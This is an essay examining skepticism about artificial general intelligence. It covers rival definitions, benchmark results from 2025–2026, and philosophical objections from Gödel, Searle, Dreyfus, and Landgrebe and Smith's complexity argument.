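# Skepticism about artificial general intelligence, and what surprising AI abilities show about it

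## Three different doubts about general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. It contrasts with narrow AI, such as a chess program. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on the risks of military technology, but hardly anyone noticed. A group of researchers came up with it again around 2002, when Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested it for a book title, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). They wanted a term for the field's original ambition because "artificial intelligence" had come to include narrow tools such as spam filters.

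People who doubt that AGI is coming doubt different things. Some hold that no computer system can be an AGI (the impossibility claim). Others think AGI may be possible but that scaling or refining current machine learning will not produce it (the current-methods claim). A third view is that general intelligence will not appear as an unintended by-product of building something else, so somebody has to set out to build it and know how to do so (the no-accident claim).

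### Who holds which claim

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the impossibility claim that "no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence". They argue that a human mind belongs to a class of complex systems that mathematics cannot adequately model, and that a computer can only run mathematical models.

The best-known holder of the current-methods claim is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on neural networks. In a May 2025 interview, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he dismissed the idea that scaling up large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would be enough to match human intelligence: "This is just not going to happen." LeCun has a stake in the question, since his startup, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion for a rival approach,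 as Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports. The companies that sell LLMs have a larger stake in the opposite view.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the no-accident claim in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), where he thought it unlikely that "more computation" would "just magically get to intentional intelligences". He compared the problem to flight. Winged aircraft had existed for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does. Faster computers helped, but the decisive step was working out the equations of stalling. Brooks was writing about machines with goals of their own, which are not quite the same as AGI, but his point that understanding comes first and raw computation does not replace it applies to AGI too.

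LeCun holds the current-methods claim but rejects the impossibility claim. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will someday equal humans in every domain. Other combinations are coherent too. Someone might think current methods are enough for AGI, provided that engineers deliberately train each of its component skills. Someone else might think LLMs are a dead end and still expect a different sort of system, built for some other purpose, to turn out to be general. Only the impossibility claim implies the other two, because if no machine can be an AGI, then no LLM can, and no machine will become one by accident. Neither of the other claims implies impossibility, so a list of things LLMs do badly, however long, does not show that machines cannot think.

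These claims can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows only that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. That would make their argument similar to the current-methods claim, but about mathematics rather than LLMs. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a brain's dynamics might be computable if anyone knew them, but they argue that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions, even with any mathematics that humans could devise.

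Another kind of doubt is about timing. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's overview of AGI skepticism, Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, allowed that AGI "might happen someday" but doubted that it would within a couple of centuries. His forecast is compatible with any view about methods.

### How current systems learn

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by some of the parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple curved function and passes the output on.

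Training means choosing the parameters. The developer picks a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is, and tries to make its average over the training examples small. The usual procedure is gradient descent. For every parameter, the computer works out the slope: how much the average loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. It then moves them all a little way downhill:

new value = old value − step size × slope

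Repeated over enormous numbers of examples, this produces a network that does the task, although no programmer wrote down the rules it follows.

An LLM is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11. LeCun, who had spent a decade trying to train networks by prediction on video, told Manyika he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction works so well for text.

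Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model makes many attempts at a problem, something scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For conversation, the scores come from people or from a second network trained to predict their ratings. For programs and mathematical proofs, a computer can often check the answer, so practice takes little human effort.

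Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and the computation devoted to it. Developers measure improvement with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. SWE-bench, for instance, has 2,294 software problems from real projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Benchmark scores can be misleadingly low or high. Landgrebe and Smith recount that in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from a supposedly cleaned-up version of SWE-bench that a strong model had kept failing. It found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, a case of benchmark contamination, which raised scores.

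### Rival definitions of AGI

Some definitions of AGI require human-level performance across a wide range of abilities. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They give a model the kinds of test that psychologists give people and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) takes a similar approach, using ten faculties, including attention and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. It considers only what a system accomplishes, not how. Anyone who thinks the inner workings matter will reject that choice.

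OpenAI's charter defines general AI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a similar test in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026). A judge designs several days of remote work, for example training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, and the machine passes if it does as well as a skilled human. Neither the machine nor the human sees the tasks beforehand, so developers cannot tune a model to them.

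The third approach looks at how efficiently a system learns. François Chollet created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) summarises his 2019 definition of AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems it was not designed for. On this view, having many skills proves little, because a system could have acquired them through a vast amount of practice. In ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, the player enters an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans.

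A system can be high on one of these quantities and low on another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against the main definitions. The claim held only where task performance was the measure. It failed on learning efficiency and on the psychological test battery, where models had serious gaps, for example in storing long-term memories. It could not be judged on the economic definition without data on how far AI was replacing labour. The scoring was one author's own, but the pattern is hard to dispute.

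### One model, several verdicts

A model that beats most people at most problems that can be solved on paper would be an AGI if AGI means performance on such problems. If AGI means the ability to learn an unfamiliar task as quickly as a person does, we can't tell from this description whether the model qualifies.

Something close to this model existed in July 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the newest models fantastic at programming and at agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions by itself. It also reported that GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which human testers can solve every environment.

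That month LeCun and Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, had an exchange over the word "general". LeCun's objection to the word is set out at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans specialize in what evolution needed from them and cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is superb at chess by human standards but poor compared with an ordinary computer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these and cover only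 a small fraction of possible problems. The fraction is certainly tiny, since there are about 10^308 ways to map ten yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output, and nearly all of them are patternless.

For the same reason, though, missing the rest may not matter. Nobody needs to solve patternless problems, and a machine could match humans without solving them. When LeCun tells Manyika that "there can never be a completely general intelligence", he is objecting to the word "general" rather than claiming that AGI is impossible. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. This is, if anything, more demanding than most definitions of AGI.

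Assessments of AI's ability to learn then changed quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. It adds that ARC Prize itself does not treat a top score as proof of AGI, and that Astra had no direct results on several other proposed components of general intelligence.

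Astra looked weaker on the economic definition. Huxiu reports that it could work independently on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate. Few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments, and at an 80% success rate the reported limit was only about 70 minutes.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025. AI has also settled famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. Their reliability on long tasks is still uneven.

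### What would count against each claim

The no-accident claim is awkward to test because OpenAI and its competitors are openly trying to build AGI, so nobody would call their success an accident. A particular ability can still be unintended, however. Useful evidence against the claim would therefore be a broad skill that a model's makers neither trained for nor can explain. Some candidates come from Brooks, who wrote in 2014 that deep learning did little to help a machine know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, explain how it knows something, or say what would follow if that knowledge were false. LLMs now answer such questions, and no engineer programmed the answers. The claim would gain support if each new general skill could be traced to training aimed at that skill.

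A system built by current methods would disprove the current-methods claim if it met a definition of general AI that the skeptic had accepted in advance. That test depends on what "current methods" includes. LeCun says that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". If his 2025 sentence covers only pure LLMs, almost nothing that happened in 2026 could disprove it, but it also has little bearing on the industry, whose leading models all go through reinforcement learning as well. The claim is worth arguing about only if it covers these additions too. At Brown in April 2026, LeCun said that within five years people might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. A human-level system developed from today's LLMs before 2031 would prove him wrong, and a long plateau despite heavy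 spending would count in his favour.

A single working AGI would refute the claim that AGI is impossible, but no run of failures could prove it. Landgrebe and Smith accept the second point, writing that the flaws in benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence without showing that it is impossible. They do predict that machines will fail tests that use fresh material, keep changing and resist tuning, because machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. Repeated success on previously unsolved problems would therefore count against their argument, though not strictly against their conclusion. They could answer that a proof or a puzzle game is a closed world with fixed rules, whereas intelligence shows itself in open ones. But that answer would remove mathematics, long a standard example of human intelligence, from the evidence on either side.

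## Arguments from logic and the nature of mind

No run of failures can prove that AGI is impossible, so anyone who claims it is needs an argument from principle. The mathematician Alan Turing collected most of the candidate arguments in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He then answered nine objections to the idea that a machine could do well at the game.

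Some of the nine objections Turing considered are of little interest now, such as the one that telepathy would give the human player an advantage. But three grew into the best-known philosophical arguments against AI: that mathematical logic limits what machines can do, that a machine would have no real thoughts behind its words, and that no set of rules covers what people do. Turing thought that people who raised the mathematical objection would mostly accept his imitation game as a test, but that people who raised the theological one would probably not be interested in any test.

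### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system consists of some starting assumptions (axioms) and rules for deriving further statements from them, all so exact that a machine could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about what a system can prove into statements about numbers. For any such system F, he could then construct a sentence G that amounts to this:

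G: "F cannot prove G."

Suppose F proved G. F can check proofs, so it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this to argue that minds are not machines. A machine has a finite number of parts, so its types of operation and built-in assumptions are also finite in number. Someone could write these down as rules and axioms, and everything the machine can produce as true would then be a theorem of some formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot produce as true. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, and the same argument applies to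 any other machine.

Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, because the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a rule for adding such sentences forever becomes part of the system, and the enlarged system still has a truth it cannot prove. Turing had objected that a person can triumph over only one machine at a time. Lucas had a good answer. If the mind is a machine, it must be a particular machine, so it is enough to show that each one fails.

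The argument's weak point is its assumption that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if F is consistent, and any reasonably strong F can prove that conditional statement too. But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. So the person outdoes the machine only by knowing that the machine is consistent. A person might reasonably claim to know this about a short list of axioms, but nobody could establish it by inspecting a brain or a neural network with billions of parameters.

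The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that humans are inconsistent machines. The theorem would then not apply to them, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including G. Lucas replied that people who notice a contradiction in their views withdraw one of the two claims, and that they are unwilling to assert just anything. He compared human inconsistencies to the occasional malfunctions of a machine and held that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's results.

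That comparison assumes that a machine makes mistakes only when it breaks down. Turing had already distinguished errors of functioning, such as an electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, as when a working machine generalises wrongly from limited evidence. An LLM that contradicts itself is still following the rules of its arithmetic correctly. But the sentences it prints are not the theorems of a consistent system, so Gödel's theorem does not prevent it from printing G together with a good informal argument for it. Lucas says that people can, in a sense, decide to be consistent, by resolving to remove contradictions when they find them. A machine could follow the same policy, though it would not guarantee consistency in either case.

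The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) accepted that mathematicians often make errors but held that this doesn't affect his argument, because errors are correctable and mathematicians can, given enough time, perceive the ideal standard for measuring them. His claim is about what humans could establish in principle, and he needs it only for statements of the form "this computation never halts". He concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm", where a sound algorithm is one that yields only truths.

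The word "knowably" leaves open a possibility that Gödel had noticed. An algorithm might match human mathematical insight even though no human could see that it is sound. Penrose grants that this is logically possible but finds it far-fetched, because natural selection could hardly have produced such a sophisticated algorithm in ancestors who had no use for advanced mathematics. He thinks selection favoured a general quality of understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. His evolutionary argument supports the claim that this understanding is general, but not the claim that it is non-computational. A general learning procedure can also produce abilities that nobody selected for, and engineers now routinely train networks whose reliability nobody can prove, including those used to find the AI-found proofs of 2026.

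Penrose has a further argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found more interesting and novel than the original one. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F contains every method of proof that humans could use.
2. I trust those methods, so F must be sound. If I add the statement "I am F" to it, the resulting system, F′, must be sound as well.
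3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is supposed to contain all such derivations. So I am not F.

Chalmers objected that the contradiction may come from another premise, that I know my own methods to be sound. Penrose answered that a system can trust itself without contradiction if it makes claims only about computations that never halt. But his example is an imaginary oracle that is always right about such claims, not a computer or a person. A computer of the relevant kind could not prove itself sound even in this limited sense without proving its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out. Assuming that humans can do it therefore means assuming that they surpass computers, which is what Penrose set out to show. He warns that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were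 fundamentally unsound. But when Gottlob Frege's formal theory of sets turned out to be inconsistent, mathematicians repaired the foundations and carried on without a guarantee of soundness.

Even a successful version of the argument would show little about AGI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, it would refute the view that a machine could have the same cognitive abilities as humans. But the only ability it identifies is recognising the truth of one's own Gödel sentence, which no job or definition of AGI requires. Lucas concedes that the question is "niggling" and expects machines to outdo humans in nearly every other respect, so a computer's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be evidence against his argument. He also allows that a very complicated system of valves and relays might come to have "a mind of its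 own" and answer Gödel questions correctly, though he would no longer call it a machine.

### The Chinese Room

Turing took the objection from consciousness from a Professor Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that by this standard, taken strictly, no one could know that other people think. He guessed that Jefferson would drop the objection if the machine could answer questions about its sonnet sensibly. The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), gave a reason to keep the objection even then.

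Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program could correctly answer that he did not eat it, although this fact is not in the story. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this view strong AI and rejected it, but he did not object to weak AI, the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind.

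Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language he doesn't know at all. Instructions in English tell him how to match symbols by their shapes alone and which ones to pass out in response to those that come in. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the instructions a program. In time his answers become "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers", but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules about the form of symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols are about).

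In what Searle calls the systems reply, researchers at Berkeley argued that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Some defenders say that his head now holds two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

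Searle is right that correct answers don't prove understanding, but his own inference is flawed. He reasons that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him. A part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a building that isn't made of glass has glass windows. The man's honest report that he knows no Chinese is evidence about the English speaker giving the report, but it doesn't settle whether the process he is running understands anything.

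The robot reply, from Yale, is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the limbs, but he knows none of this and goes on matching shapes. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has given up the view he was attacking, since they accept that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself. That is a fair point against strong AI as he defined it. But his argument that the robot understands nothing again infers what the system lacks from what the man inside it lacks, so anyone who accepts the systems reply will reject it.

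Searle's argument places no limit on performance, because he stipulates from the start that the room's answers are perfect. How well an AI system performs therefore can't refute or support his argument. He even agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "irresistible" to credit it with a mind, until we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. A system that did everything a capable human can do would be an AGI by most current definitions, but Searle would still say that it understood nothing.

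Asked whether a machine could think, Searle answers "obviously, yes", since brains are machines, and he says an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. But he denies that running the right program is ever sufficient. This is a broader thesis than the complaint that language models lack meaning because they learn from text alone, a problem that different training might fix. His target is functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains this as the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, whatever material plays those roles. Searle's thesis matters a great deal to whether a computer could have a mind, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI system will fail at any particular task.

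### Skills that nobody can write down

The argument from "informality of behaviour", which Turing rejected, is that people are not machines because no rulebook could cover every situation. A driver may know to stop at red and go at green but have no rule for both lights coming on together. Turing agreed that nobody could write such a rulebook, but he thought the argument relied on confusing rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, with laws of behaviour, the natural laws that govern a human body. People might lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be subject to laws of behaviour.

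The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much more detailed case. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, had hired him to evaluate its AI programme through his brother Stuart, who worked there (Brey, 2001). *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared the field's promises with its results. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In 1960 the chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice.

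Dreyfus thought that computers were limited because they could use only information that came in separate, unambiguous pieces. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past results, but sometimes the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent fight with the owner decides the race. A program could never finish checking every fact of this sort, but if it left them out, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered. People keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention without listing them. Language posed a similar problem. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings also depend on context, so a program that has to settle each meaning before the others can't settle any of them.

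He drew definite predictions from this. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and called one of them "totally intractable" for digital computers. That area included riddles, translation that depends on understanding the context, and recognising varied or distorted patterns. He said progress there would require an entirely different kind of computer, of which the human brain was the only known example.

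In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot put it into words. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland's *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020) illustrates this with an example from Michael Polanyi, who introduced the term. Cyclists keep their balance by steering in a series of curves towards the side on which they are falling. For a given tilt, the sharpness of each curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and knowing it would not help them balance.

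This is a severe problem when programmers have to write the knowledge into a program, because the experts they consult cannot say what they know. It is a much smaller problem for a network that learns from examples, since nobody has to list the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, handled a kind of tacit knowledge. Expert players had often been able to say only that a position had "good shape". Networks also avoid the circle of word and context. An LLM represents each word by a list of numbers and revises all the lists together, layer by layer, using the surrounding words, so it doesn't have to settle the meaning of one word before starting on the next.

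Dreyfus was therefore right about rules, and AI made its great advances in these areas after researchers stopped trying to write the rules out. But he was wrong about what digital computers could do. Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks now outperformed humans in three of the four fields where Dreyfus had seen stagnation in *Alchemy and AI*: games, translation and pattern recognition. The exception was problem solving, where AI has since settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for generations. Neural networks run as software on ordinary digital machines, although a defender could point out that Dreyfus quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's hope for a new type of computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and that a neural network is more or less that. The software specifies the network's multiplications explicitly but not its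 skill, much as one would expect from Turing's distinction between conduct and behaviour.

One of Dreyfus's worries does apply to neural networks. He thought that people have a special ability to tell essential features from accidental ones. Fjelland describes a network that distinguished huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy, until its developers found that it was relying on the snow in most of the wolf pictures. When a network learns from examples, no one has to specify the essential features, but there is no guarantee that the network will learn them.

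### Computers that are not in the world

Fjelland revived Dreyfus's argument and applied it to machine learning. He argues that AlphaGo's tacit knowledge is limited to an idealised world with fixed rules, whereas people live in a world of bodies, culture and practical activity. His main example is causation. If A is correlated with B, then B is correlated with A, but causes don't run both ways, so correlations alone are not enough to distinguish a cause from its effect. Someone has to intervene, as the physician John Snow did around 1850 when he sealed a London water pump he suspected of spreading cholera. Fjelland argues that computers cannot do this because they "are not in the world", and that AGI is therefore impossible in principle.

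He offered as evidence his own conversation with Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won a yearly Turing-test contest five times. It correctly answered whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands, but it also called the question dumb and couldn't explain why. He wrote that any child could have. But Mitsuku relied mainly on response patterns its developer had written by hand, the approach Dreyfus had criticised decades earlier. Current LLMs handle this sort of exchange easily.

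The argument about causes is stronger, but it has two problems. First, most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from reports of other people's research, and LLMs are trained on such reports too. Second, computers can intervene. An AI agent looking for a fault in a program changes one line, runs the program again and checks the result, which is Snow's method applied to software. GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar environments by acting in them. Fjelland could reply that software and puzzle games are also idealised worlds, but that would be a reason to test AI in laboratories, workshops and homes rather than an argument that computers cannot handle causes.

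Fjelland could still argue that intelligence requires a body and an upbringing. Turing had cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education needs only some two-way channel between teacher and pupil. The example is weaker than Turing thought, since Keller had a body and a sense of touch. But Fjelland concludes only that computers will never acquire human-like intelligence "as long as" they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. This conclusion wouldn't apply to a robot that did these things, so the argument doesn't show that human-like intelligence in computers is impossible in principle. The argument also concerns only human-like intelligence, and a system could match people across most cognitive tasks without being much like them.

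### What machines will "never" do

Another objection Turing considered is that, whatever machines have done so far, they will never do X. His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He noted that people seldom gave reasons for this objection. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which served one narrow purpose, and he attributed many of those machines' limitations to their small memories.

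Some of these claims are predictions that can be tested, such as that a machine cannot learn from experience or use words properly. LLMs have made the claim about words very hard to defend. The claim that a machine cannot enjoy strawberries is different, because no behaviour would convince someone who thinks that a machine can only pretend. Many claims shift from the first type to the second. Turing observed that when someone describes a method by which a machine could do X, the objector tends to find the method "rather base". The objection has then become the one about consciousness. One can tell the two types apart by asking the objector beforehand whether doing X would count, however the machine did it. Dreyfus does rather well by this standard, since he named tasks on which events could prove him wrong.

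The most influential claim of this type long predates electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She said that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing thought this was a fair reading of the evidence available to her, but he did not think it applied to all machines.

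If her remark means that a computer's output always follows from its program and its data, it is true (leaving aside random choices), but it does not rule out AGI. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". If it means that programmers must know how a task is done before a computer can do it, machine learning has shown it to be false. Trained networks recognise faces and translate jokes, although nobody knows how to write out the rules for either. Turing foresaw this when he proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

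A third reading of Lovelace's objection, close to the no-accident claim, is that a machine may acquire skills its makers cannot spell out, but only skills they were aiming at. Turing's best-known reply, that machines surprised him "with great frequency", does not answer this reading, because he admitted that most of his surprises came from careless calculation. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies. Being unpredictable did not make the program intelligent. To refute this reading, a machine would have to surprise its makers with a useful general ability that they had not trained it to have.

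## The argument that minds are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith defend the impossibility claim without appealing to Gödel or to consciousness. They accept that everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they doubt that mathematics can describe it well enough. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue roughly as follows:

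1. An AGI needs technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system in software takes a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate them, and AGI is impossible.

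Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They call anything whose behavior equations can capture, such as a clock, a logic system, even if it is complicated. They count the weather, economies and all organisms as complex systems. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that the book ascribes to complex systems, including parts that change over time, a supply of energy that keeps them from settling down, and tiny initial differences that can grow into large ones. The argument therefore applies to all organisms, not just humans, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that no machine will ever match even a crow's general cognitive performance.

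Rapaport noticed that the book also describes complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable technology. If that is the definition, premise 4 is trivially true, but premise 5 needs a proof that the brain is such a system. If the seven features are the definition, premise 4 itself needs a proof.

### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

The formal core of the argument is a property called ergodicity. If someone throws one die 6,000 times, or throws 6,000 dice once each, the average will be close to 3.5 either way. A process is ergodic when these two kinds of average agree, so that the average over time for a single case approaches the expected value E[X], which is the average over all possible cases:

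(X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T) / T → E[X] as T grows

In a non-ergodic process, the average over time either never settles or settles on a value that depends on the particular run.

In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Across many players, average wealth grows by 5% a round:

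½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a typical player wins about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the median player has about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players raise the average.

So a correct average can badly mislead people about their own prospects. But the gamble is easy to model, and a simulation of a few lines of code shows that most players will be ruined. Landgrebe and Smith say the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. If so, something besides non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

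### Where distribution shift comes in

They find it in the way machine learning works. Training makes the average loss over n examples small, and this average is called the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f is the model, each x is an input, each y is the right output and ℓ is the loss. Users care about the true risk, which is the expected loss on the inputs the model will receive in use. Developers estimate it by measuring the average loss on examples they kept out of training. This works if those examples and the later inputs come from the same probability distribution. If the distributions differ, which is called distribution shift, the estimate can be far too low. The network that recognised wolves by the snow around them had a low empirical risk, but it would have mistaken huskies photographed in winter for wolves.

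Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so a model will always encounter some situations from outside its training distribution. Low average error on the training data then does not guarantee good performance in the future.

That last step is correct, but the argument has two gaps. First, non-ergodicity does not imply distribution shift. Suppose someone picks one of two differently bent coins at random and then tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic, because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin was picked. Yet that coin's chance of heads never changes, and a few hundred tosses are enough to estimate it well. Second, and more importantly, a model with no guarantee of success may still succeed. Its performance after a shift depends on how much the new situations have in common with the old ones, and on whether it can take in new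 information, as an LLM does when it reads an unfamiliar document in its prompt.

### Children and crows have the same problem

If distribution shift made general intelligence impossible, people and crows could not have it either. A child's experience is also a limited sample of a changing world, yet someone who grows up in a village may later cope with a foreign city and a job that did not exist when they were at school.

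Landgrebe and Smith reply that brains can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is what they mean by intelligence. This exempts children and crows, but then the statistics alone no longer support the conclusion. The argument now requires brains to do something that no algorithm can do, and the paper doesn't identify what that is, beyond describing organisms as complex systems themselves. The claim that brains are unprepared is also doubtful, because a crow faces a new puzzle with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years.

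Simon asks what it means for people to cope with complex systems. Individuals are not good at predicting hurricanes or stock-market crashes, and the best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If coping requires accurate models, people can't cope either, and if rough approximations are enough, computers can use them too.

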